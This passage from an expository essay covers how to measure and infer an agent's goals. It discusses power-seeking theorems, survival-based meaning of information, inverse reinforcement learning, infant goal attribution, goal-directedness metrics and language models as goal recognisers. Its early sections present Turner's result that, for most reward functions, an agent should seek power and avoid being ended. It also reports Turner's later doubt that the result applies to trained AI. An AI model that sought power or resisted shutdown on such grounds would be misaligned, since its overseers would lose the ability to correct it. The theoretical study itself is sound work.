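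The key ranks highest because it serves two goals. But an average doesn't show how many goals a thing serves. A tool worth 0.3 under each of ten goals has the same average as one worth 3 under a single goal and nothing under the other nine. To tell them apart, we also need to look at each tool's value under each goal, and even then the comparison depends on using the same scale for every goal.

An object's average worth also depends on how common each goal is. If 90% of agents at the junction wanted the apple and the rest were evenly split, the apple's average worth would be 0.656 and the key's 0.062. Turner and colleagues deal with this by asking what holds for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

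Suppose one path leads to a single room and another leads to a hall with two rooms, and the agent will stay forever in the room it chooses. Three different rewards can be distributed among the rooms in six ways, and in four of them the best room is off the hall. So whatever the three rewards are, an agent that cares enough about the distant future should head for the hall in most cases. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for environments where the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a dead player has only one future. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid immediate capture by a ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

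"Most" here refers to a count of possible assignments. The paper acknowledges that some may be much more likely than others in practice, since designers try to choose good reward functions. It also describes an environment in which the path to greater power is a detour for most goals. This can happen when a few goals benefit so much that they raise the average.

Turner later became sceptical about applying these results to AI. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal presentation of the work, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it described unrealistically what reward functions do when a system learns. This objection weakens any inference from the theorems to what a trained system will do, but it doesn't affect the definition of power, which depends on an environment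 and a set of goals.

### Information that keeps a system in existence

All of these measures require a goal or a set of goals. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) object that when a scientist assigns a goal to a system, any information that helps achieve it is meaningful to the scientist rather than to the system. They propose asking instead which information a system needs to keep existing.

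Kolchinsky and Wolpert start with the statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings, measured in bits. If a bird has hidden food in a forest and remembers where, the state of its brain is correlated with the state of the forest. They imagine scrambling this correlation, for instance by moving each bird to a random forest, while leaving everything else as it was. The value of the information is the difference between how well the birds survive with and without the scrambling.

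A bird in the wrong forest can't find its food and is more likely to die within the year, so its information about its own forest has a high value. Rocks moved from one field to another crumble no faster. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean under a cool atmosphere doesn't affect it much over an hour either, because it needs warm water but no information about where that water is.

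Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy to measure survival in any physical system. A system has low entropy when it is almost certainly in one of a few states, rather than any of a great many. Living things have to keep their entropy low because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their atoms are alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate puts that fraction at about 1 in 2 to the power of 46 million. But low entropy does not guarantee that a system stays the same kind of thing, since, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

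Scrambling only part of the correlation between an agent and its environment shows which bits matter to the agent. In one model, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle place knows which, so it has about 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to know which of the three middle places has the food. If we scramble that information, the agent does equally well with the remaining 1.37 bits or so, and these are the meaningful ones.

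Redundancy complicates this test, as it does with the two keys. If an animal knows of two equally good sources of food and has time to reach only one, we can scramble its knowledge of either one without harming it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method then gives more than one answer about which information is meaningful, so the observer can at least tell that there is redundancy.

We can also apply the scrambling test to goals by measuring the loss in value instead of the loss in viability. When the two doors are equally likely, a gem-seeker that trusts a scrambled sign goes to the right door half the time, so its situation is worth 0.469, exactly as if there were no sign. But suppose the gem is on the left 90% of the time, and the scrambled sign also points left 90% of the time, regardless of where the gem is. Without a sign, the agent would always try the left door first and be right 90% of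 the time, but if it trusts the scrambled sign, it is right only 82% of the time. Scrambling the sign therefore lowers the situation's value by about 0.067, while removing it lowers the value by only 0.037, because a scrambled sign misleads the agent as well as depriving it of information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure depends on what a system does with its information, whereas the worth of an object depends on the best that an agent could do with it. If an agent never looks at the sign, scrambling it makes no difference, however useful the sign could have been. Information can also have negative value by their measure, as in their example of a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims the other way. Accurate information about where the food is could never harm an agent that chooses the best policy.

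The deeper disagreement is about whether meaning depends on survival. For Turner, a sign that leads to a gem is meaningful to a gem-seeker, but for Kolchinsky and Wolpert it is meaningful only if the gem helps the agent continue to exist. They concede that the scientist also chooses the measure of survival, so their account still relies on some outside assumptions. They defend this measure by arguing that it applies to any physical system, that continued existence is almost always necessary for doing well by any other standard, and that it may be possible to derive the measure from the system's physics.

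The second of these arguments is the best, and it fits the finding that staying alive is useful for most goals. But it supports survival as a common means, and an agent may give up its life for some other end. For example, a honeybee that detects an intruder at the hive may sting it and die. The information about the intruder has negative value if we take the bee as the system, but may have positive value if we take the whole colony. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the scientist choose this boundary, though they suggest looking for the one that maximizes the amount of meaningful information. If we describe the bee as an agent whose goal is to protect the colony, we can explain why the intruder matters to it without redrawing the boundary.

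## How can an observer work back from behaviour to a goal?

All the calculations so far started from a known goal. An observer at the junction has to work out the goal from what the agent does. She sees it step towards the key, but its goal could be the key itself, the gem behind the door, or even the apple.

The standard approach is to list the goals the agent might have, work out what an agent with each goal would do in this environment, and favour the goals that predict what the agent did. The second step repeats our earlier calculation from goal to behaviour for each candidate goal. It also requires an assumption about how well the agent chooses its actions.

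### If the agent never makes mistakes

The simplest assumption is that the agent's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh use, a reward function R qualifies if, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy, and P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action *a* in every state. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

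In the formula, (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state onward under the policy, including the reward for the state itself. Multiplying it by P_π gives what the agent can expect if it follows its policy now, and multiplying it by P_a gives what it can expect if it takes action *a* now and then returns to its policy. So the condition is that the agent could not do better, in any state, by departing from its policy for one step.

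If an agent can't gain by departing from its policy once, it can't gain by departing several times either. The last departure in a series gains nothing by itself, so the agent can leave it out and lose nothing. The same is then true of the departure before it, and so on back to the first.

Suppose the observer knows that only the apple and the gem can carry a reward, and knows the agent's full policy, which is to fetch the key and then the gem wherever the agent starts. The most informative state is the one where the agent is one step from the apple and doesn't have the key. Going to the apple would be worth 0.9 of its reward, but the agent instead walks ten steps for 0.349 of the gem's reward. The apple's reward can therefore be at most 0.387 times the gem's.

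If the observer has only watched the agent walk from the junction to the key and on to the gem, she learns less. The agent passed up an apple three steps away, so she can conclude only that the apple's reward is at most 0.590 times the gem's. This limit corresponds to the earlier switching weight of 0.63.

Each comparison of this kind is a linear inequality in the rewards. Together, the inequalities define a flat-sided region of reward functions that all fit the behaviour equally well. The region always includes the reward function that is 0 everywhere, so Ng and Russell's algorithms need a further rule for choosing a more informative one.

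The condition also leaves no room for mistakes. If an agent seeking the apple takes one wrong step down the key path, the observer has to rule out the apple goal permanently, even if the agent walks straight to the apple on every later trial. Real agents make such mistakes, so most later work assumes a weaker condition.

### If the agent sometimes makes mistakes

A soft-optimal agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. The probability that it takes action *a* in state *s* is

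P(*a* | *s*, R) = exp(β Q\*(*s*, *a*; R)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(*s*, *b*; R))

where Q\*(*s*, *a*; R) is the best value the agent can attain if it takes action *a* first, and the sum runs over all the actions *b* open to it. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best. The formula makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

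The observer can then compare goals by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability she gave the goal before she saw the agent act. For each goal, she multiplies the prior by the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did. She then rescales the products so that they add up to 1, which gives the posterior probability of each goal.

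Suppose the agent is at the junction, the door is locked, β is 10, and the three goals are equally likely at first. The agent first steps towards the key. To find how probable this step was under each goal, we need the values of all three possible first steps. For example, a gem-seeker that starts down either of the wrong paths has to turn back and needs ten steps instead of eight, so the value of that first step is 0.349 rather than 0.430.

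| Goal | Value of a step towards the apple | Value of a step towards the key | Value of a step towards the gem | Probability of the step towards the key | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 0.349 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.531 | 0.38 |
| Apple | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.167 | 0.12 |
| Key | 0.656 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.50 |

The apple is now an unlikely goal, as we would expect. The key is more likely than the gem, even though an agent with either goal should start towards the key. This is because a wrong first step lowers the value by 0.154 for a key-seeker but only 0.082 for a gem-seeker, so a gem-seeker is more likely to take one.

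This lead depends heavily on the assumptions. With a β of 100, neither agent would take the wrong path, and the key and the gem would each have a posterior of 0.50. With a β of 1, the agent would act so erratically that one step would reveal little about its goal, and even the apple would still have a posterior of 0.31. Doubling the gem's reward would have the same effect on a gem-seeker as doubling its β. The gem-seeker would then start towards the key with a probability of 0.720, and the gem's posterior would be 0.45, slightly above the key's 0.44. So the observer cannot easily separate how much an agent wants something from how reliably it acts.

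The observer's conclusion also depends on her priors. If she had known that 90% of agents at this junction want the apple and the rest are evenly split, she would still give the apple a probability of 0.71 after the first step, and would attribute the step to a mistake.

Each further step gives the observer more evidence. With equal priors and a β of 10 again, if the agent continues to the key, the posterior is 0.59 for the key, 0.38 for the gem and 0.04 for the apple. If the agent then walks back to the junction and takes a step towards the gem, the gem overtakes the key, by 0.64 to 0.35, and the gem's probability rises to 0.89 once the agent reaches it. These figures assume that the agent takes a step at every turn. The key goal still has a probability of 0.11 at the end because a key-seeker that has collected its reward has no reason to prefer one direction over another, and might have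 wandered to the gem by chance.

The observer can also use the posterior to predict what the agent will do next, without settling on one goal. She averages the predictions she would make under each goal, weighted by that goal's probability. After the first step, for instance, the chance that the agent will carry on to the key is 0.72.

### Do people reason this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether this calculation matches the way people judge one another's goals. The paper opens with a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, and runs back the other way. She may just be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for somewhere else. These explanations require different lists of candidate goals, so the researchers built a model for each.

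In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right-hand corners. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. There were 99 different animations.

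When the wall was solid, the alien had to go round it to reach either A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely until it had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, people thought an alien that went round the wall was less likely to be heading for B, because it could have taken a short cut to B through the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of the three models and of a simple rule based only on the alien's latest step. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point.

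| Model of the alien's goal | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals did best in both experiments. The fixed-goal models did badly in the second experiment because they had to give the same answer for every point on a path, whereas people's answers varied along it. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, and it fitted people's ratings best with a low β.

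The simple rule, which considers only where the alien is heading, did almost as well as the best model because the two made similar predictions for most of the animations. Their predictions differed in certain mazes with a gap, where the alien had gone round the wall and its latest step was equally good for A and for B. The rule rated the two goals about equally, but people rated A nearly twice as likely, as the best model predicts, so they must have remembered the earlier part of the path.

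This is good evidence that people weigh behaviour against goals in roughly this way when they are given the possible goals. The participants knew that the alien had a goal and which three places it could be. The models also assume that the alien knows the whole maze. The experiments don't show how people come up with candidate goals, which is often the hard part.

### Infants and other people's goals

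Some of this ability appears in the first year of life. In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment in which babies watched a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys, for instance a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Once the babies had lost interest, the toys were swapped. The person then reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy, which was now in the old place.

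Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches in the absence*, describes an experiment in which 6- and 9-month-olds had seen a person reach for a bear. They looked longer when she then reached to the same place for a different toy than when she reached to a new place for the bear. Psychologists usually take longer looking to mean that an event was unexpected, so the babies seem to have expected her to go on wanting the bear. If they had been following the movement of her arm, the reach to a new place should have surprised them more. Infants don't respond this way when the thing that moves does not look like an agent.

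"She wants the bear" and "she reaches to the left" predict the same movements while the bear is on the left. Watching more of these reaches would not have helped the babies or the experimenters tell the two explanations apart, but swapping the toys did.

Baker and colleagues also review studies which found that infants expect agents to be efficient. If a shape on a screen has been jumping over a barrier to reach something and the barrier then disappears, infants expect the shape to take the new straight path. The psychologist György Gergely and his colleagues proposed that infants relate the action, the goal and the physical surroundings without yet thinking about what the agent believes. Baker's models have the same structure.

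Efficiency tells an observer which goal an agent has. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants can also infer how much the goal is worth. They assume that an agent chooses by utility, which is the reward of reaching the goal minus the cost of the action:

U(*A*, *S*) = R(*S*) − C(*A*)

In the first of three experiments, 24 infants watched a cartoon character approach two others, one at a time, with a barrier dropping in its way. To reach one of them, the character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one. If the character jumps only when the reward outweighs the effort, the first target is worth a low jump but not a medium one, and the second is worth a medium jump but not a high one. The second is therefore worth more to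 it. Counting successes would not show this, because the character reached the two targets equally often and turned back from them equally often.

The infants then saw the character between the two targets on level ground. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the target it had worked less hard to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other.

A higher jump is also longer and faster, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. The second experiment, again with 24 infants, used ramps of different steepness to control for both, and the looking times were 30.9 and 27.1 seconds. The third used gaps of different widths, so the character never had to climb over or up anything. The 32 infants in that experiment looked for 23.1 seconds at the lower-value choice and 17.5 seconds at the other.

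The differences were modest, and looking times varied widely between infants. But the effect went the same way in all three experiments, and Liu and colleagues had fixed their predictions for the last two in advance. It is less clear whether the infants were responding to effort or danger. Before the third experiment, they saw a ball roll into the gaps and shatter, so they may have thought of a wide gap as dangerous rather than tiring. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants weigh risk against reward as they weigh effort. Either way, the infants treated the effort or danger the character accepted as a sign of how much it wanted the target.

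### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Bayes' rule compares the goals on the observer's list. It always gives them probabilities that add up to 1, even if the agent is a leaf blowing about and none of the goals explains its behaviour. So the observer also needs to know how well the best goal explains the behaviour in absolute terms.

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can tell her this. Its full name is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and for a policy π and a goal R it is

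MEG(π, R) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))]

Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for R with reliability β, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and the expected value is over what the agent does when it follows π. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the agent's choice, and the second measures how well random guessing would predict it. MEG is therefore how much better we can predict the agent's choices by supposing it has this goal.

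The paper gives the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, at random. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the prediction's average log probability is −0.50. A random guess has an average log probability of log(1/2), or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

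A score would be hard to interpret without comparing it to the score for random guessing. An average log probability of −0.50 is poor when one option is always chosen, but very good when there are a hundred options to choose from. Subtracting the score for guessing also means that MEG is never below 0, because a β of 0 reproduces the random guess. The maximum MEG is higher for a longer task because there are more decisions that a random guess could get wrong.

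Choosing the best β for each goal deals with the problem of units that we met at the junction. If we double the gem's reward, halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so the score doesn't change. We can also now justify using the soft-optimal policy, because it is the most random of all the policies that earn a given average reward. By using it, we assume nothing about the agent except the average reward it earns.

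β can also be negative, which describes an agent that tends to choose the worst action. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 as well. This makes sense if we want to know whether the mouse's behaviour has something to do with the cheese, though it is an odd thing to call pursuing a goal.

As with Dennett's lectern, we can always say that an agent's goal is to do whatever it does, a goal it pursues perfectly. To avoid this trivial result when using MEG, the observer must specify what the goal may be about and exclude the agent's own actions. Suppose a mouse always runs left, wherever the cheese is. If its goal may concern only whether it gets the cheese, the mouse scores 0, because it gets the cheese half the time, as it would by moving at random. If the goal may concern its movements, the mouse scores the maximum of 0.69.

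So the measure is trivial unless the observer chooses sensibly what to consider, which is part of Rajcic and Søgaard's complaint. If we leave out whatever the mouse really wants on the left, we will wrongly conclude that it wants nothing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* discusses both dangers, and warns that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative, because the text consists of the model's own actions.

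When the goal is unknown, we can search a class of reward functions for the one that gives the highest score. The researchers tried this in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the agent had to get from one top corner to the other without going over a cliff between them. The score correctly fell towards 0 as they made the agent's choices more random.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent still followed the best policy, but its score for the true goal fell because many other policies would now have done well too. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal square, so a goal that rewarded only those nearest squares explained its route better than its real goal did. An observer who looks for the best fit may credit an agent with a narrower goal than it has.

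*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a test that is quick to compute but can only indicate that an agent is probably pursuing some goal, not which one. Xu and Rivera generate some policies by picking reward functions at random and finding good policies for them, and others by picking policies completely at random. A policy counts as goal-directed if it is much more likely to have come from the first procedure than from the second. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart in 10,000 small random environments with ten states each. The best clue was whether the policy got the agent stuck in one place, since policies that serve some goal usually keep moving.

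### Language models as observers

Large language models are trained on many descriptions of what people do and why. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this lets them infer goals without special training or examples. The tests used four kinds of planning problem, including stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. Each model received a formal description of the problem, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and some of the actions from an agent's plan. It had to give each goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tied.

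The researchers compared the models with an older program that uses landmarks, actions that every plan for a goal must include. The program scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks the agent has already performed. At the junction, the landmarks for the gem might be picking up the key, opening the door and taking the gem. Once the agent has the key, the gem scores 1/3, the key scores 1 and the apple scores 0.

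An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the observer saw 10%, 50% or all of the agent's actions, and the average number of goals the observer named after seeing 10%.

| Observer | 10% of actions | 50% of actions | All actions | Goals named at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 1.3 |
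| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 0.1 |

When only a few actions have been observed, GPT-OSS appears to do better than the landmark program because it lists nearly five goals per answer. If an answer that lists several goals gets only partial credit, the landmark program leads by 39.4% to 27.6%. When all the actions have been observed, GPT-OSS lists 1.3 goals on average and is slightly ahead on this stricter measure, by 94.2% to 89.1%.

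GPT-4o hardly improves, even when it sees ten times as much of the plan. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on prior knowledge of such problems and fails to use new evidence. In Bayesian terms, it doesn't update its prior. They point out that it was right every time in the simplest problems, which had only two possible goals. But this was not much of an achievement, because with 10% of the actions it named an average of 1.9 of the two goals.

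The comparison between models is less clear because the prompt did not mention that some of the agent's actions might be missing. GPT-OSS's responses sometimes pointed out that an action was impossible without an earlier one that was missing, and in one case it rated all the goals equally. Qwen sometimes labelled the whole sequence impossible instead of answering, and it often returned nothing at all. An observer who knew about the gaps could have treated a missing step as a clue to what the agent had already done.

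The models also had to give their scores before their explanations. GPT-OSS generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o, so GPT-OSS probably did most of its reasoning before it answered. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case it wrote that none of the possible goals included a certain block, when several did. Gusmão and colleagues have not yet tested whether GPT-4o would use the evidence better if it could reason before scoring.

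## Why can one behaviour fit many different goals?

Suppose the observer watches the agent at the junction until she knows its whole policy, which is to fetch the key and then go to the gem. This policy is optimal for the gem goal but also, as we have seen, for the key goal and for a reward function that is 0 everywhere. Watching longer can't help her tell these apart, because she already knows what the agent will do in every state.

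A goal is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every other goal. By this strict standard, behaviour in a single environment never identifies a goal. But some of the goals that remain differ only in ways that don't matter.

### Changes to a reward that change no choice

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them either, provided that all trials last equally long or go on for ever. At the junction, adding a constant can change them, because the trial ends when the agent reaches the apple. With a bonus of 1 for every step until then, an apple-seeker would get 9 by standing still for ever and only about 3.17 by walking to the apple.

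Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. We give each state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and change the reward for a step from *s* to *s′* to

R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

A step to a state of higher potential usually earns extra, and a step to a state of lower potential costs something. States in which the trial is over must have a potential of 0. Along any route, the amount added on arrival at a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only the potential of the starting state is left:

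V′(*s*) = V(*s*) − γΦ(*s*)

Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

For example, let the potential be 1 while an apple-seeker carries the key and 0 otherwise. The agent now gets a reward of 0.9 for picking up the key, a penalty of 0.1 for each later step with the key, and a penalty of 1 for ending the trial with it. The penalties exactly cancel the reward, though somebody who looked only at the 0.9 might conclude that the agent likes keys. Walking straight to the apple is still worth 0.729, and fetching the key first 0.478.

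If we carry these rewards over to another environment, the penalties may no longer cancel the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the straight route is worth 0.125 and the detour 0.202, so the agent would fetch a key it has no use for. The inferred reward can also fail when the transition rule changes. Suppose the observer assigns the 0.9 to the last step along the key path rather than to getting the key. This makes no difference while the key is there. But if somebody takes the key away, an agent with the inferred reward would pace back and forth at the end of the path, collecting 0.9 each time and never incurring the penalties.

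### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function an observer could not detect from various kinds of data. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and the right model of how the agent chooses. They also allow a reward to depend on the state an action leads to. "Redistribution" in the table means changing the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same.

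| Data | Changes the observer cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent that takes every best action at least sometimes | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
| Policy of a soft-optimal agent with a known β | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact total reward of each complete trajectory | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |
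| A person's noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every start, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |
| A person's noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps |

The first row shows that the three goals we began with are indistinguishable only because an optimal agent may break ties in any way. If agents took each of their optimal actions at least sometimes, a key-seeker would wander once it had the key, and an agent with the all-zero reward would wander from the start.

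Mistakes give the observer extra information, because people make fewer of them when the difference in value between the options is larger. Suppose a person compares the apple-seeker's straight route, worth 0.729, with its detour, worth 0.478. With a β of 10, the person prefers the straight route about 92% of the time, and an observer who knows β can use this percentage to calculate the difference of 0.251. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only which route was better. This advantage depends on people making mistakes exactly as the formula assumes, which Skalse and colleagues think unlikely.

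An observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can use almost any of these data. The main exception is a set of comparisons made without mistakes. If we know only that someone prefers a gem to an apple, and an apple to nothing, we can't tell whether they would prefer a guaranteed apple to a 50% chance of a gem.

The ambiguity becomes much more serious in a new environment. At the junction no step ever fails, so the observer can't learn how much the agent values slipping. A reward of 100 for slipping on the apple path fits all its behaviour. If the floor then becomes icy and one step in ten fails, this reward function gives an average of 10 for every attempt to walk down that path. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment, the average reward inferred there could be any number. This result requires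 rewards that depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can still mislead the observer, as it did when the key was missing.

### When the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses

Some errors in the observer's model of the agent matter little. If she knows a soft-optimal agent's full policy, a wrong value for β changes only the scale of the rewards she infers.

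An error in the discount factor is worse because it can make the observer rule out the true rewards. She concluded earlier that the apple's reward is at most 0.590 times the gem's, but that limit assumes a discount factor of 0.9. If the factor is really 0.95, the limit is 0.774, and she will have wrongly ruled out a ratio such as 0.7.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions under which the standard models of an agent can be slightly wrong and still lead to sound conclusions. They consider some error unavoidable, since a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They cite Chan and colleagues, who found empirically that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward but that a better model reduces them,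 and Freedman and colleagues, who found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. At the junction, an observer who didn't know that a fallen tree blocked the apple path might conclude that the agent had no interest in apples.

Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, rather than by the rule used so far, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full amount. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. But when it is time to exercise, doing so is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

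A person may join a gym planning to exercise, then change their mind when it is time to go. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting, the only kind under which such reversals never happen, might conclude that this person enjoys owning a gym membership. Knowing about the reversals does not solve the problem, because it is no longer clear what the best policy is. A person who foresees the change of mind, for example, will not join at all. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents like this, even an observer with the right model generally can't learn enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

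### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

An observer might try to learn both the agent's goals and her model of the agent from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skill and biases. A pair (*p*, R) fits the observed policy π if *p*(R) = π.

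Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. The table gives four pairs of planner and reward function that fit an agent that always walks straight to the apple.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Get the apple | Take the best action |
| Avoid the apple | Take the worst action |
| None (all rewards are 0) | Walk to the apple whatever the goal |
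| Take the steps it actually takes | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, since each planner can cover every environment.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper can either bring about the walk to the apple or prevent it, but doesn't know whether the apple's reward is 1 or −1. Either choice could turn out 0.729 worse than the other. If the helper tosses a coin, it loses half of that on average, whichever goal the agent has. According to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Everitt and colleagues, if the reward function could be anything, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

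When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That helps little here, because "it wants to avoid the apple and takes the worst action for doing so" seems hardly more complicated than "it wants the apple and takes the best action to get it". Armstrong and Mindermann make this comparison exact by defining the complexity K of a thing as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

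If we have a program for any pair that fits, we can turn it into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So K(π) ≤ K(*p*, R) + *c*, where *c* is the length of a few lines of code. Conversely, a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a program for the planner that ignores its goal, paired with the all-zero reward. Writing *p*_π for that planner, we have K(*p*_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + *c*. Together these give

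K(*p*_π, 0) ≤ K(*p*, R) + 2*c*

for every pair that fits, including the true one. So this useless explanation is always among the simplest. Similarly, we can turn the true pair into one with the opposite goal by reversing both the reward and the planner, which also takes very little code.

This proof assumes a reasonable programming language. We could invent a language with a one-letter name for the true pair, but we would have to know the true pair to do so.

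Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the useless ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main reason is that describing a person's biases takes a lot of information. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of the planner would have to include such details. Views about which choices are rational also differ between cultures, and even within the same person on different occasions, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine which choices are rational.

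Critics reply that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion nobody draws. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to a starting state. By the same reasoning, a law that ignored the starting state and produced this history anyway would be about as simple. The parallel is good, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know a person's goal. Two theories that produce the same history make the same predictions about it, so either will do for predicting it. A helper, however, acts on the reward function without the planner. One of the pairs in the table would lead it to fetch the apple, and another to keep the apple away.

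Others have proposed different measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores its goal runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but a combination that uses one useless pair in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

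Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's goals, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The infants' expectation that agents take efficient routes may be one of them. The result shows that inferring goals depends partly on assumptions as well as on behaviour, but it doesn't show that the task is hopeless.

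### Separating goals from beliefs

Even if an agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour can also fit different goals when we don't know its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob. She holds a full house, which will lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet instead of giving up the hand. Her call is rational if she wants the money and has judged from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker. It is also rational if she has the opposite goal of losing to Bob, in order to charm him, and has judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

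We could tell which is right by looking at how Alice reached her decision, particularly whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

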